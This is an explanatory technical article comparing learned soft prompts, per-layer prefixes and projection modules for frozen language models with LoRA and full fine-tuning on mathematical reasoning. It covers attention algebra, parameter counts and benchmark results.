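# Learned prefixes and projection modules for reasoning in frozen language models, compared with full fine-tuning

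## What is trained when a language model stays frozen?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which its developer sets during pre-training, a long training run on large amounts of unlabelled text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes two usual ways to adapt the model to a particular task after pre-training. Fine-tuning keeps adjusting the weights, using labelled examples of the task. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and describes the task in the model's input.

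Prompt-side adapters combine features of prompting and fine-tuning. The model's weights stay frozen, as in prompting, but training produces a set of vectors that are added to the input and need not correspond to any words. Researchers proposed the basic forms in 2021 for tasks such as turning tables into sentences. More recently, several groups have applied them to reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics, where the usual practice is to retrain the weights. If training a few million parameters could work as well as retraining eight billion, one copy of a model could serve many tasks, and its original abilities would still be available without the adapter. This has to be tested experimentally, and the published comparisons are easy to misread without checking what was trained in each.

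### What the model reads

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks each one up in an embedding table that holds one vector per vocabulary entry. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta often used in this literature, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position, called the hidden state, in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

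Attention is the part that matters most for what follows. Write H for the hidden states that enter a layer. The layer multiplies H by three weight matrices to get queries, keys and values, and combines them:

Q = H·W_Q,  K = H·W_K,  V = H·W_V,  output = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d)·V

The model takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at that position and at every earlier one. The softmax turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Keys and values for earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and computes only the new token's. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) describes this cache as the model's working memory.

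Chain-of-thought reasoning relies on the key-value cache. The model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and each step adds keys and values that later tokens can attend to. Useful entries placed in the cache at the start can therefore affect the whole solution, and the attention formula does not require them to come from text.

### Adding vectors

The simplest method is the soft prompt in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), a matrix P of p trainable vectors, each as wide as a token embedding. If X holds the embeddings of the n input tokens, the model receives the joined sequence [P; X], of length p + n. Training raises the probability of the correct output given [P; X]. Gradients pass back through every frozen layer, but only P changes. The vectors enter only at the first layer, so the frozen weights compute their keys and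 values in later layers. Lester and colleagues used 100 vectors by default and found only marginal gains beyond 20.

A per-layer prefix drops that constraint. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, treated the activations at every layer as free parameters. In the notation of Gupta and colleagues, each layer gets m trained keys, P_K, and m trained values, P_V, which sit in front of the ones that come from the text:

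K̃ = [P_K; K],  Ṽ = [P_V; V]

Every query now attends to the prefix and the text together. Gupta and colleagues point out that two familiar methods are special cases of this. In ordinary prompting with examples, the prefix contains the keys and values that the frozen model computes from worked examples, and nothing is trained. In a soft prompt, the prefix contains the keys and values that the model computes from trained input vectors. A per-layer prefix can therefore do whatever a soft prompt of the same length can, and more, although what it can express is also limited.

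Li and Liang found that updating the prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and initial values. They instead used a feed-forward network to generate the prefix from a smaller matrix, and trained the network and matrix together. After training, they discarded the network and kept only the prefix it had generated.

Papers use the term "prefix" inconsistently. In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) use "prefix" and "soft prompt" interchangeably for vectors that enter only at the input layer, which are soft prompts in the sense above. Other papers, such as *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (Tomar, Nakov and Wang, 2026), use "prefix" to mean the first words of a written answer.

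A trained soft prompt or per-layer prefix is the same for every question, whereas a projection module lets the vectors vary with the question. In *SoftCoT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a small assistant model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, reads the question followed by a few placeholder tokens. A linear layer then converts the assistant's last hidden state at each placeholder from a vector of 2,048 numbers to one of 4,096. The larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the resulting vectors, called soft thought tokens, straight after the question and then writes its reasoning. Both models stay frozen, and only the linear layer is trained.

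### Changing the weights

Full fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and lets training move any of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to avoid what this costs with GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes for every fine-tuned copy. Their method, low-rank adaptation, keeps a weight matrix W of size d × k fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

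W + BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k

The addition has r × (d + k) trainable numbers, far fewer than the d × k in W, because the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. Using rank-4 additions on GPT-3's query and value matrices reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

LoRA also leaves the original weights frozen during training, and papers that use it often describe the base model as frozen, so that word alone does not distinguish LoRA from a prompt-side adapter. LoRA's update BA changes how the model transforms every token, whereas a prefix gives the model additional context. After training, BA can be added into W, and the adapted model then runs exactly as fast as the original. A prefix cannot be merged this way because it occupies positions in the sequence that every query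 has to attend to.

### Learning from solutions or from rewards

The same parameters can be trained with different methods, wherever they are located. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in example solutions, given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, and a program checks each final result and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question, compares each reward with the group's average, and makes the better-than-average answers more likely.

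Either objective can be used with any of the locations. Gupta and colleagues train a per-layer prefix on example solutions, and SoftCoT trains its linear layer on them too. Xu, Chen and Chen's IMAX trains a pool of soft prompts on rewards while the model stays frozen. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, uses rewards to train LoRA, with both GRPO and an older algorithm, PPO. Hu and colleagues described LoRA as agnostic to the training objective when they introduced it.

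To isolate the effect of where the trained parameters are, one has to hold the objective, the data and the starting model fixed. If a soft prompt trained on rewards beats a model whose weights were fine-tuned on example solutions, the rewards may explain the difference. Few papers control for this across the whole range of locations. The IMAX experiments make the right comparison by including GRPO on soft prompts and GRPO on all the weights. The SoftCoT experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include a rank-16 LoRA baseline with the same kind of loss but no full fine-tuning, so they cannot show how a projection module compares with full fine-tuning.

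### The size of each component

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the 8B model 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. A configuration file for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Hugging Face lists the same sizes and a width of 128 for each head. Keys and values are therefore each 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers wide, a quarter of the hidden size. The assistant model's file, also on Hugging Face, gives its hidden size as 2,048.

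| Trained component | Calculation | Parameters | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 100 vectors | 100 × 4,096 | 0.41 million | 0.005% |
| Per-layer prefix, 100 positions | 100 × 32 × 2 × 1,024 | 6.55 million | 0.08% |
| LoRA, rank 16, query and value matrices | 32 × 16 × (8,192 + 5,120) | 6.82 million | 0.08% |
| Linear projection, 2,048 to 4,096 | 2,048 × 4,096 | 8.39 million | 0.10% |
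| Full fine-tuning | every weight | 8.03 billion | 100% |

In the LoRA row, 8,192 is the sum of the query matrix's dimensions (4,096 + 4,096), and 5,120 is the sum of the value matrix's dimensions (4,096 + 1,024). The total in the last row includes about 6.98 billion weights in the layers and 1.05 billion in the input and output embeddings. These counts are calculated from the same dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which is listed in another configuration file on Hugging Face.

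Apart from the soft prompt, the small components are all about the same size at these settings, and their order means little. A per-layer prefix needs more parameters as it gets longer. Gupta and colleagues tried lengths of up to 1,024 positions, and a prefix that long would have 67 million parameters on Llama-3.1-8B, ten times the LoRA figure. The projection stays at 8.39 million however many soft thought tokens it produces, but it needs a second model of a billion parameters running alongside the first. Shared key-value heads also reduce the size of the prefix. In a model of the same size whose keys and values were as wide as its hidden states, 100 prefix positions would need 26 million parameters instead of 6.55 million.

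The table also counts the parameters one has to keep after training, which can be fewer than the parameters one trains. In their table-to-text experiments, Li and Liang generated their prefixes from rows of 512 numbers. On Llama-3.1-8B, a prefix position consists of 65,536 numbers across all layers, so even a single linear map from 512 to 65,536 numbers would add 34 million weights during training, all of which could be discarded afterwards.

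### Tests and scores

Four benchmarks recur in this literature:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems with numerical answers, 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing.
- MATH collects harder problems from high-school competitions; many papers test on a subset of 500, MATH-500.
- GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, at graduate level.
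- AIME is an American invitational mathematics examination with 30 problems a year, each with a whole number as its answer.

The benchmarks differ in size, so one question is worth less than a tenth of a percentage point on GSM8K, half a point on GPQA-Diamond and 3.3 points on a single year's AIME. An apparent gain on AIME can therefore come from one lucky answer.

Baseline scores for the same frozen model also vary between reports. The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* reports that the instruction-tuned version scores 84.5% on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt. In the SoftCoT experiments, Xu and colleagues measured the same model without examples at 79.61%, plus or minus 0.81 over five runs. The scores differ by about five points before any adapter is trained, so an adapter's gain is meaningful only against a baseline that the same team measured with comparable prompts and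 the same scoring.

Most papers report accuracy on one answer per question. The IMAX paper samples four answers and reports both Pass@4, the share of questions for which at least one answer is correct, and Avg@4, the mean accuracy of the four. The two can differ widely. A model that gets exactly one answer in four right on every question scores 100% on Pass@4 and 25% on Avg@4, while a model that always solves a quarter of the questions and never solves the rest scores 25% on both. Pass@4 rewards variety among the answers, which is useful if there is a way to pick out the correct one, but much less useful to a user who sees a single reply.

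### Four questions for the comparison

The obvious question is whether the model with an adapter is as accurate on the target task as the fully fine-tuned model when both are trained on the same data.

Forgetting is the loss of ability on tasks the model could do before training. A frozen model's weights do not change, so turning the adapter off restores its original abilities. While it is on, however, vectors that help with algebra could still make the model worse at other tasks, and only a test with the adapter on can show whether they do.

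Dataset transfer means applying a trained adapter, without further training, to a dataset it was not trained on. A prefix trained on GSM8K that also raised scores on MATH would be an example.

Papers often conflate two claims about generality across models. The first is that the recipe works again when someone retrains the adapter from scratch for another model. The second, adapter transfer, is that the trained vectors themselves can be reused in another model. This is a much stronger claim, and mismatched dimensions alone often rule it out. *HHR* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, lists a hidden size of 2,560 for Qwen3-4B, so a soft prompt made of 4,096-number vectors does not fit. Mistral-7B-Instruct has the same hidden size, number of layers and number of key-value heads as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a Llama prefix would load into it. But that prefix was fitted to Llama's weights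 and might not do anything useful with Mistral's.

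## How does a learned prefix change what a frozen model computes?

Simple algebra gives the exact effect of a per-layer prefix on a single attention head and shows a limit on what any prefix can do there. Researchers disagree about how much this limit constrains a model with dozens of layers. The answer matters for reasoning because a prefix that can only bring out existing skills should help with mathematics the model partly knows but fail on anything new to it.

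### The effect on one attention head

Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and each head has its own queries, keys and values. Take one head and one query q. For every text token j, let s_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) be its exponentiated score, a positive number that is larger when the token's key matches the query better. Without a prefix, the head's output is an average of the values, weighted by these scores:

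old output = Σ s_j v_j / S,  where S = Σ s_j

Now add m prefix positions with exponentiated scores g_i and values p_i, and let G = Σ g_i. The softmax divides everything by the larger total S + G:

new output = (Σ s_j v_j + Σ g_i p_i) / (S + G)

Let λ = G / (S + G), the prefix's share of the attention. The first sum equals S times the old output, so the expression becomes

new output = (1 − λ) × old output + λ × (Σ g_i p_i / G)

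He, Ma and colleagues derived this form in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021). The last bracket is a weighted average of the prefix values. It contains no keys or values from the text, so the text affects it only through the query.

Suppose two text tokens have exponentiated scores of 1 and 3, so their attention weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Adding a single prefix vector with an exponentiated score of 4 raises the total from 4 to 8, and the weights become 0.125 and 0.375 for the text tokens and 0.5 for the prefix. If the text tokens' values are 10 and 20 and the prefix's value is 40, the output moves from 17.5 to 28.75, halfway to 40. A different prefix would change λ, the prefix's share of the attention, and the value that the output moves towards. It could not change the 1 to 3 ratio between the text tokens' weights, because both always shrink by the same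 factor.

### Eliciting skills and installing them

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, built a theory of prefix tuning on the fact that a prefix can only reduce a head's attention to all the words in the text by the same proportion. Full fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices, so it can make a head attend to different words. Petrov and colleagues confirmed the prefix's limit on the first layer of LLaMA, a predecessor of Llama-3.1. After they rescaled the attention over the text to add up to one, it was the same with and without a prefix, and the formula predicted the head's output.

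They then trained very small transformers on number sequences, to see which new tasks a prefix could teach.

| Pretraining | New target | With a prefix | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort digits in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% | 85% with full fine-tuning |
| Four tasks, mixed at random: sort up, sort down, add 1, add 2 | One of the four, on demand | 90% to 98% | 22% to 25% before training |
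| The same four tasks, deeper model | Sort up, then add 1 | 93% | 0% before training |
| The same four tasks, deeper model | Count how often each number occurs | 1% | 92% with LoRA |

The first model had one layer with one attention head, which learned to attend to the smallest digits first. Sorting in descending order requires attending to the largest first, and full fine-tuning reversed the attention pattern. With a prefix of one vector, the model kept attending to the small digits. In the counting task, the model has to replace each digit with the number of times it appears, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. Petrov and colleagues applied rank-1 LoRA to the feed-forward networks of a four-layer model, using exactly as many parameters as a prefix of 12 vectors. LoRA learned to count but the prefix did not, so the number of parameters cannot explain the prefix's failure.

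During pre-training, a model may see "I didn't enjoy the movie" followed by a reason, a sentiment label or a French translation. It learns all three continuations, but the sentence alone does not determine which should follow. To explain the successes in the middle rows, Petrov and colleagues suggest that attention works on several candidate tasks at once, and that the push from a prefix selects which one the later feed-forward network carries through to the output. In the four-task model, the activations at the last input position formed a separate cluster for each prefix. Without a prefix, they had no visible relation to the task the model went on to perform.

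Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view using probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data, and a prompt as evidence that narrows down the current task. On this account, no prompt is enough for some target tasks, which require changing the weights.

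These findings don't settle whether a prefix can improve mathematical reasoning. A large model has been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics, and writing a better solution may require little more than selecting and combining what it learned. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that prefixes can be powerful where the model has transferable skills, and they leave open how far the limits they describe apply to large pretrained models. Their experiments with a one-vector prefix in a one-layer model also test the case where those limits are most restrictive.

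### Several vectors

With one prefix vector, the weighted average in the formula is just that vector's value, so the prefix always shifts the output in the same direction. With several, each query can weight the prefix positions differently, so the shift can vary from query to query, but it always lies in the space that the m prefix values span. He et al. compare m, separately for each head, with the bottleneck width of a small trainable network inserted in the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, where each head's value vectors have 128 dimensions, 128 prefix positions are enough to shift a head's output in every direction.

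The vectors in a trained prefix may receive attention in nearly the same proportions whatever the input. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on an emotion-classification dataset and measured how the attention on the prefix was divided among the ten positions. In the first layer, the proportions hardly changed from one input to another, so the ten vectors acted almost like a single vector. In the third layer, however, the proportions for three positions varied substantially.

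In principle, many vectors could do much more than select a task. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, studied a one-layer attention network with random weights, which has no skills to elicit. They proved that a suitable soft prompt makes it approximate any function of a single query token that changes gradually enough (technically, any Hölder continuous function). Each prompt vector stores one example. Its key gives a high score to queries near a particular point, and its value holds the function's value at that point. Attention then averages the stored values nearest to the query, which is a standard statistical method called kernel regression. The prompt must receive nearly all the attention so that the query token's own value does not disturb the average.

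The construction needs many prompt vectors when the inputs vary along many dimensions. For functions with a bounded slope, Hsu and Lai's error bound falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+D)), where n is the number of prompt vectors and D is the number of dimensions along which the inputs vary. Halving the bound takes four times as many vectors when D is 2, and 64 times as many when D is 10. The function also depends only on the query token. In a word problem, the model has to relate several tokens to each other, and the fixed ratio still applies to those tokens within the layer.

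Other universality results cover whole sequences, but their proofs use specially chosen frozen weights. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class when given the right prompt, and also identifies failures in weaker transformers. Petrov and colleagues later proved their own universality result. They consider it consistent with the limits they reported earlier, because the specially built model never needs a new attention pattern. A survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), adds that such guarantees do not imply that training would find the right prefix in practice.

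### Many layers

The fixed ratio holds only in the layer where the prefix acts. The output of that layer feeds the next one, and there the ratio can change. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two layers, leaving out the feed-forward network between them. Let h_i be the first layer's old output at position i, λ_i the prefix's share of attention there, and c the value of a single prefix vector. The second layer receives (1 − λ_i)h_i + λ_i c. Let B be the product of its frozen query and key matrices. Up to a constant factor, the score between positions i and j, before exponentiation, is then

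(1 − λ_i)(1 − λ_j) h_i·B·h_j + λ_i(1 − λ_j) c·B·h_j + (1 − λ_i)λ_j h_i·B·c + λ_iλ_j c·B·c

The first term is the old score, scaled down. The second raises the score of any token whose content matches c, which can change the ranking of the text tokens. If the added terms multiply the first token's exponentiated score by six relative to the second's, the ratio of 1 to 3 from the earlier example becomes 2 to 1.

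A learned prefix still can't change how the model matches tokens by content. Only the first term compares the content of one token with that of another, and it does so through the frozen matrix B. Full fine-tuning can change B and so create new rules for which pairs of tokens should match. Feed-forward networks and further layers complicate the prefix's effects, and for deep models Petrov and colleagues argue only that the prefix's expressive power is probably still limited.

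Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, looked for the effect in larger models. They trained a prefix for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, plotted the final layer's attention between real tokens on two test inputs, and found that the pattern had changed considerably. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they compared the 18th layer's hidden states with those of the original model, using a similarity score where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. The score was 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors and 0.80 with 64, compared with 0.998 for a LoRA-trained model. These results agree with the two-layer algebra and contradict the common summary that a prefix cannot alter attention.

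Wang and colleagues conclude that something else must explain why prefixes often do worse than LoRA on recent models, and they point to λ, the prefix's share of the attention. If the text's total score grows from 4 to 40 as a solution gets longer and the prefix's stays at 4, λ drops from 0.5 to 0.09, and the prefix has little influence left. Training can raise the prefix's scores to compensate, but the prefix may then draw too much attention away from the question while the text is short. This looks like a serious problem for reasoning, where solutions run to thousands of tokens. But Gupta and colleagues report gains on GPQA-Diamond with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so it does not always stop prefixes from helping.

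### New directions in one layer

Gupta and colleagues defend prefixes with a different measure. An attention output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it can never leave the space that those vectors span. They ask how many directions outside that space each method can add in one layer, for one fixed text. Let t be the rank of the context, meaning the number of linearly independent hidden states in the text. Let r be the LoRA rank, m the prefix length and ν the number of dimensions that the text's values leave unused. The largest number of new directions is

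LoRA: min(t, r, ν)  prefix: min(m, ν)

LoRA changes a token's value from x·W_V to x·(W_V + BA), where BA is LoRA's low-rank update. Across a text, the added values are the hidden states multiplied by BA, so their rank cannot exceed that of either matrix. Prefix values are not computed from the text's hidden states, so only the prefix length limits how many directions they can add. For a text of t = 200 tokens and plenty of unused dimensions, LoRA of rank 16 adds at most 16 directions, while a prefix of length 100 adds up to 100. LoRA applied only to the query and key matrices adds none, because it reweights the existing values without changing them.

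In the worked example, the context has the smallest possible rank because every token's hidden state is a multiple a_i of the same vector. All the values therefore lie on one line. Tokens with positive a_i belong to class 1 and should produce the output e_1, while tokens with negative a_i belong to class 2 and should produce e_2. The two targets have length one and are perpendicular to each other and to the line.

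Suppose there are ten tokens, six in class 1 and four in class 2, and the loss is half the total squared error. With LoRA on queries and keys, every output stays on the original line, which is orthogonal to both targets, so the loss cannot fall below 5. Adding LoRA on the values can change the line's direction, but the outputs still lie on a single line, whatever the LoRA rank. The lowest loss is then 2, reached by fitting only the six tokens of class 1. A prefix of two vectors can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Its values are e_1 and e_2, and its keys are large vectors that point in opposite directions, so that tokens of class 1 attend almost entirely to the first vector and tokens of class 2 to the second.

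The example is valid and compatible with Petrov and colleagues' theory. The ratios between the text tokens' attention weights never change. The layer stops using the text's values, much as in Hsu and Lai's construction, and returns a stored answer for each query. The theorem covers the number of directions available, but not how the outputs depend on the text. LoRA computes its new values from each token, whereas prefix values are the same for every question.

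Whether a prefix can add more directions than LoRA also depends on the settings. When the context rank and the LoRA rank both exceed m, LoRA can add more if enough unused dimensions remain. With r = 128 in the example of the 200-token text, LoRA's limit is 128 and the prefix's is 100. Gupta and colleagues compare prefixes only with LoRA, but the same reasoning extends to full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit on its update and so can add min(t, ν) directions. A prefix can add more than that only if it is longer than the context rank. Gupta and colleagues note that writing out a chain of thought can raise the context rank, which relaxes the limit it places on LoRA and full fine-tuning.

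The theorem treats attention as one wide head, but a head in Llama-3.1-8B has values only 128 numbers wide. A few hundred varied tokens could span that whole space, leaving no unused dimensions. Then ν would be zero, and neither method could add anything in the theorem's strict sense.

Gupta and colleagues used a looser criterion. They counted the dimensions that hold 90% of the variance of each head's values in the final layer of LLaMA-2 7B on GSM8K problems. In most heads, these were fewer than half of all dimensions. After training, typically 70% to 90% of the prefix values' size lay outside them. The prefix-tuned model's last-layer representations also had an effective rank about 20% higher than those of the models trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

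By the paper's formula, a random vector would have about 71% of its length outside the main dimensions if these made up half of the total, and about 87% if they made up a quarter. The trained prefixes' 70% to 90% falls in the same range, so it does not show that training moved them toward the unused directions. The higher effective rank is better evidence that the prefix has a lasting effect on the model's representations, although a higher rank need not make the answers more accurate.

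### What training finds

A prefix is useful only if gradient descent can find it. Gupta and colleagues compared prefixes trained directly with prefixes generated by a small network during training, a technique Li and Liang introduced for stability. The generated prefixes gave higher accuracy at every size, with the largest gains for small prefixes. After training, both kinds are lists of keys and values, and direct training could in principle have produced the same list, so the difference must come from how they were trained. Starting from the embeddings of real text also gave better results than starting from random numbers.

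*Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) offers a statistical explanation for why the generating network improves results. The network ties each prefix key to its value through a shared structure. This restricts what the prefix can express, but the paper shows that it also reduces the number of examples needed to estimate the prefix well.

A longer prefix can do at least as much as a shorter one, because the extra positions can have keys that attract almost no attention. Yet Li and Liang's scores peaked at 200 vectors for summarisation and 10 for turning tables into text, then fell slightly with longer prefixes. We therefore cannot predict from expressive power which method will score higher on GSM8K.

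### Why a soft prompt is more constrained

In Llama-3.1-8B, a position's keys and values contain 65,536 numbers across all layers, and a per-layer prefix allows each one to be trained freely. A soft prompt has only a 4,096-number input vector to train at each position. The frozen model computes every layer's keys and values from these input vectors, which limits the possible combinations, so an adjustment that suits layer 20 may cause an unwanted change in layer 5.

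Petrov and colleagues describe a related conflict within a single layer. When frozen matrices compute both the key and the value from one trained vector, that vector must both attract attention and push the output in a useful direction. They define prefix tuning this way too, with one trained vector per layer. Gupta and colleagues use a version in which keys and values are separate parameters, which removes the conflict.

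Soft prompts are nevertheless more flexible than text. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, it produced 24,426 different continuations. By adjusting a single soft vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences in a search that was not exhaustive. Prefix vectors in the deeper layers add more flexibility. In Li and Liang's table-to-text experiments, training prefix vectors only at the embedding layer gave significantly lower scores than training a full prefix.

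The effect of learned vectors also depends on whether they come before or after the question. Vectors placed before the question cannot attend to it, so they produce the same keys and values in every layer, whatever the question is. Vectors placed after it, such as SoftCoT's soft thought tokens, can attend to it, and Petrov and colleagues warn that the limits they describe may not apply in this case.

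### Moving the prefix outside the attention head

Wang and colleagues designed PrefixMemory-Tuning, which first appeared under the name Prefix-Tuning+, to end the competition between prefix and text. They take the prefix's contribution out of the softmax and replace it with a separate term:

new output = old output + φ(q)·M

Here M is a trained matrix and φ is a fixed function applied to each number in the query. The factor 1 − λ is gone, so the text keeps its full contribution, and the added term no longer shrinks as the text gets longer. The model also no longer attends to extra vectors. Instead, M is a small trained module inside the layer, which makes the method a borderline case of a prompt-side adapter.

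They tested it on three classification tasks with one training example per class: 6 examples for date questions from BIG-Bench, 28 for emotions in GoEmotions and 14 for topics in DBpedia. The accuracies below are means over five trials, with no spread reported.

| Model and task | PrefixMemory | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix, 32 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, dates | 71.2% | 38.8% | 67.4% | 21.3% |
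| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, emotions | 45.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% | 5.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, topics | 92.7% | 92.6% | 90.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, dates | 76.6% | 67.4% | 61.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, emotions | 37.3% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, topics | 96.9% | 94.4% | 89.5% | 82.0% |

The new term still depends only on the query, and the attention ratios within the layer stay the same. PrefixMemory-Tuning therefore keeps the restriction that Petrov and colleagues emphasised, but it still does well, at least on these tasks. That supports the view that the restriction was not what limited ordinary prefixes here. It does not prove that competition for attention was the cause, because the method also replaces a list of vectors with a more flexible matrix. Six training examples are also a poor test of full fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues used one fixed learning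 rate, although Li and Liang found that prefixes are very sensitive to it.

For mathematics, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to criticise flawed solutions and compared their method with LoRA alone. With 50,000 training examples, their method scored 60.0% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, compared with 47.5% for LoRA. On AIME 2024 the scores were 23.3% and 16.7%, a difference of two problems. On Minerva-Math, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, they were 62.5% and 23.9%. Most of the Minerva-Math gap appeared as the training set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 examples, while the AMC23 score did not change. They call the method a proof of concept.

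### Adapting only the prompt tokens

Ma, He and Fei (2025), in *PrAd*, keep the prompt at its original length and change how the model processes it. They insert adapters, small trainable networks that compress a vector, apply a simple nonlinear function and expand it again. In the parallel version, the adapter's output is added to that of a frozen part M of the layer, but only at the positions of the prompt x. The tokens y that the model has already generated go through M alone:

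[x′, y′] = M([x, y]) + [A(x), 0]

The model runs the adapters once, while it processes the prompt, and stores the resulting keys and values in its cache. It then generates the answer with its original weights, so the adapters don't slow generation. The adapters can be initialized to have no effect on the model, which makes training them more stable than training a prefix.

PrAd has more control over attention than a fixed prefix. An adapter changes the hidden state of each prompt token according to its content, and the next layer computes new keys and values from these states. This can change how much generated tokens attend to one word of the question relative to another. Ma and colleagues report results equal to or better than those of other lightweight methods on six general language tasks, including sentiment classification, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and turning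 tables into text. In a long mathematical solution, most of the context would soon consist of generated tokens, which the adapter does not modify.

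## Do learned prefixes match full fine-tuning when both learn from worked solutions?

On the published evidence, a per-layer prefix can come close to full fine-tuning on school mathematics and may equal it on graduate-level science questions. Most of that evidence comes from a single paper, whose main result is based on 198 questions. Soft prompts perform less well, but they generally outperform the frozen model alone.

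### Soft prompts help on average and harm some answers

Fan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption*, trained soft prompts of 100 vectors on three mathematics datasets. They noticed that a soft prompt could make a correct answer wrong. On one GSM8K problem, the frozen model answered correctly by itself but made a reasoning error when they added the trained vectors. They wanted to know what had changed inside the model.

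To measure influence, they used a saliency score. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, then adds up the results over a layer's heads:

S = | Σ_h A_h · ∂L/∂A_h |

Attention weights alone can be misleading, because a token may attend strongly to a position without affecting the output. In that case, the gradient and the score are both close to zero.

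The soft prompt's influence on the question and the solution peaked between layers 2 and 10. In some problems, a single soft vector had far more influence than the others. Fan and colleagues called this accumulation when the vector's score was more than ten times the prompt's average. In a sample of 100 problems, when accumulation occurred in the early layers, the later half of the solution also tended to depend heavily on the soft prompt in the last layer. This late dependence was stronger on average in 50 wrong answers than in 50 correct ones.

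They conclude that a soft prompt works as a hint that helps the model understand the question and begin a solution, but that later steps should build on the question and the steps already written. Wang and colleagues worried that a prefix loses its influence as the text gets longer, whereas in these soft-prompt experiments, too much influence late in the solution was associated with errors. The samples are small, however, and the errors could be causing the late influence, since a model might rely more on the soft prompt after its solution has gone wrong.

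Their remedy, Dynamic Prompt Corruption, has two stages. In the first, the model solves the problem with the soft prompt intact. The method then counts the tokens in the second half of the solution that depend on the soft prompt more than the first half did on average. If the share of such tokens passes a threshold, the method treats the answer as suspect. In the second stage, it masks the soft vector with the strongest accumulation, removes the smallest 10% of the values in the other vectors, and has the model solve the problem again.

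| Model | Dataset | Frozen model alone | Soft prompt | Soft prompt with corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | GSM8K | 29.5% | 38.1% | 41.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | MATH | 2.0% | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | AQuA | 21.0% | 22.4% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 64.9% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | MATH | 30.0% | 33.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | AQuA | 34.0% | 38.5% | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 37.9% | 49.5% | 51.1% |
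| Mistral-7B | MATH | 5.1% | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA | 26.0% | 28.7% | 31.9% |

AQuA is a set of algebra word problems, each with five answer options. Its standard test set has 254 questions. The table doesn't report the spread for any score.

The soft prompt beats the frozen model in all nine rows of Fan and colleagues' table. This contradicts the claim in their introduction that soft prompts do worse than the original model on complex reasoning. They do show that the soft prompt makes the model fail some questions it had answered correctly, but in every row it fixes more questions than it spoils.

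The gain varies widely by model, from 11.6 points on GSM8K for Mistral-7B to 0.6 for Llama-3-8B. The smaller gain is about 8 questions out of 1,319, and the standard error of a single Llama-3-8B score is 1.3 points, so the gain could easily be chance. Llama-3-8B already solved most of the problems, which left less room for improvement. Its soft prompt also started from random numbers, while the prompts for the other two models started from the text of a worked example. Gupta and colleagues found that prefixes work better when they start from text, and the same may be true of soft prompts.

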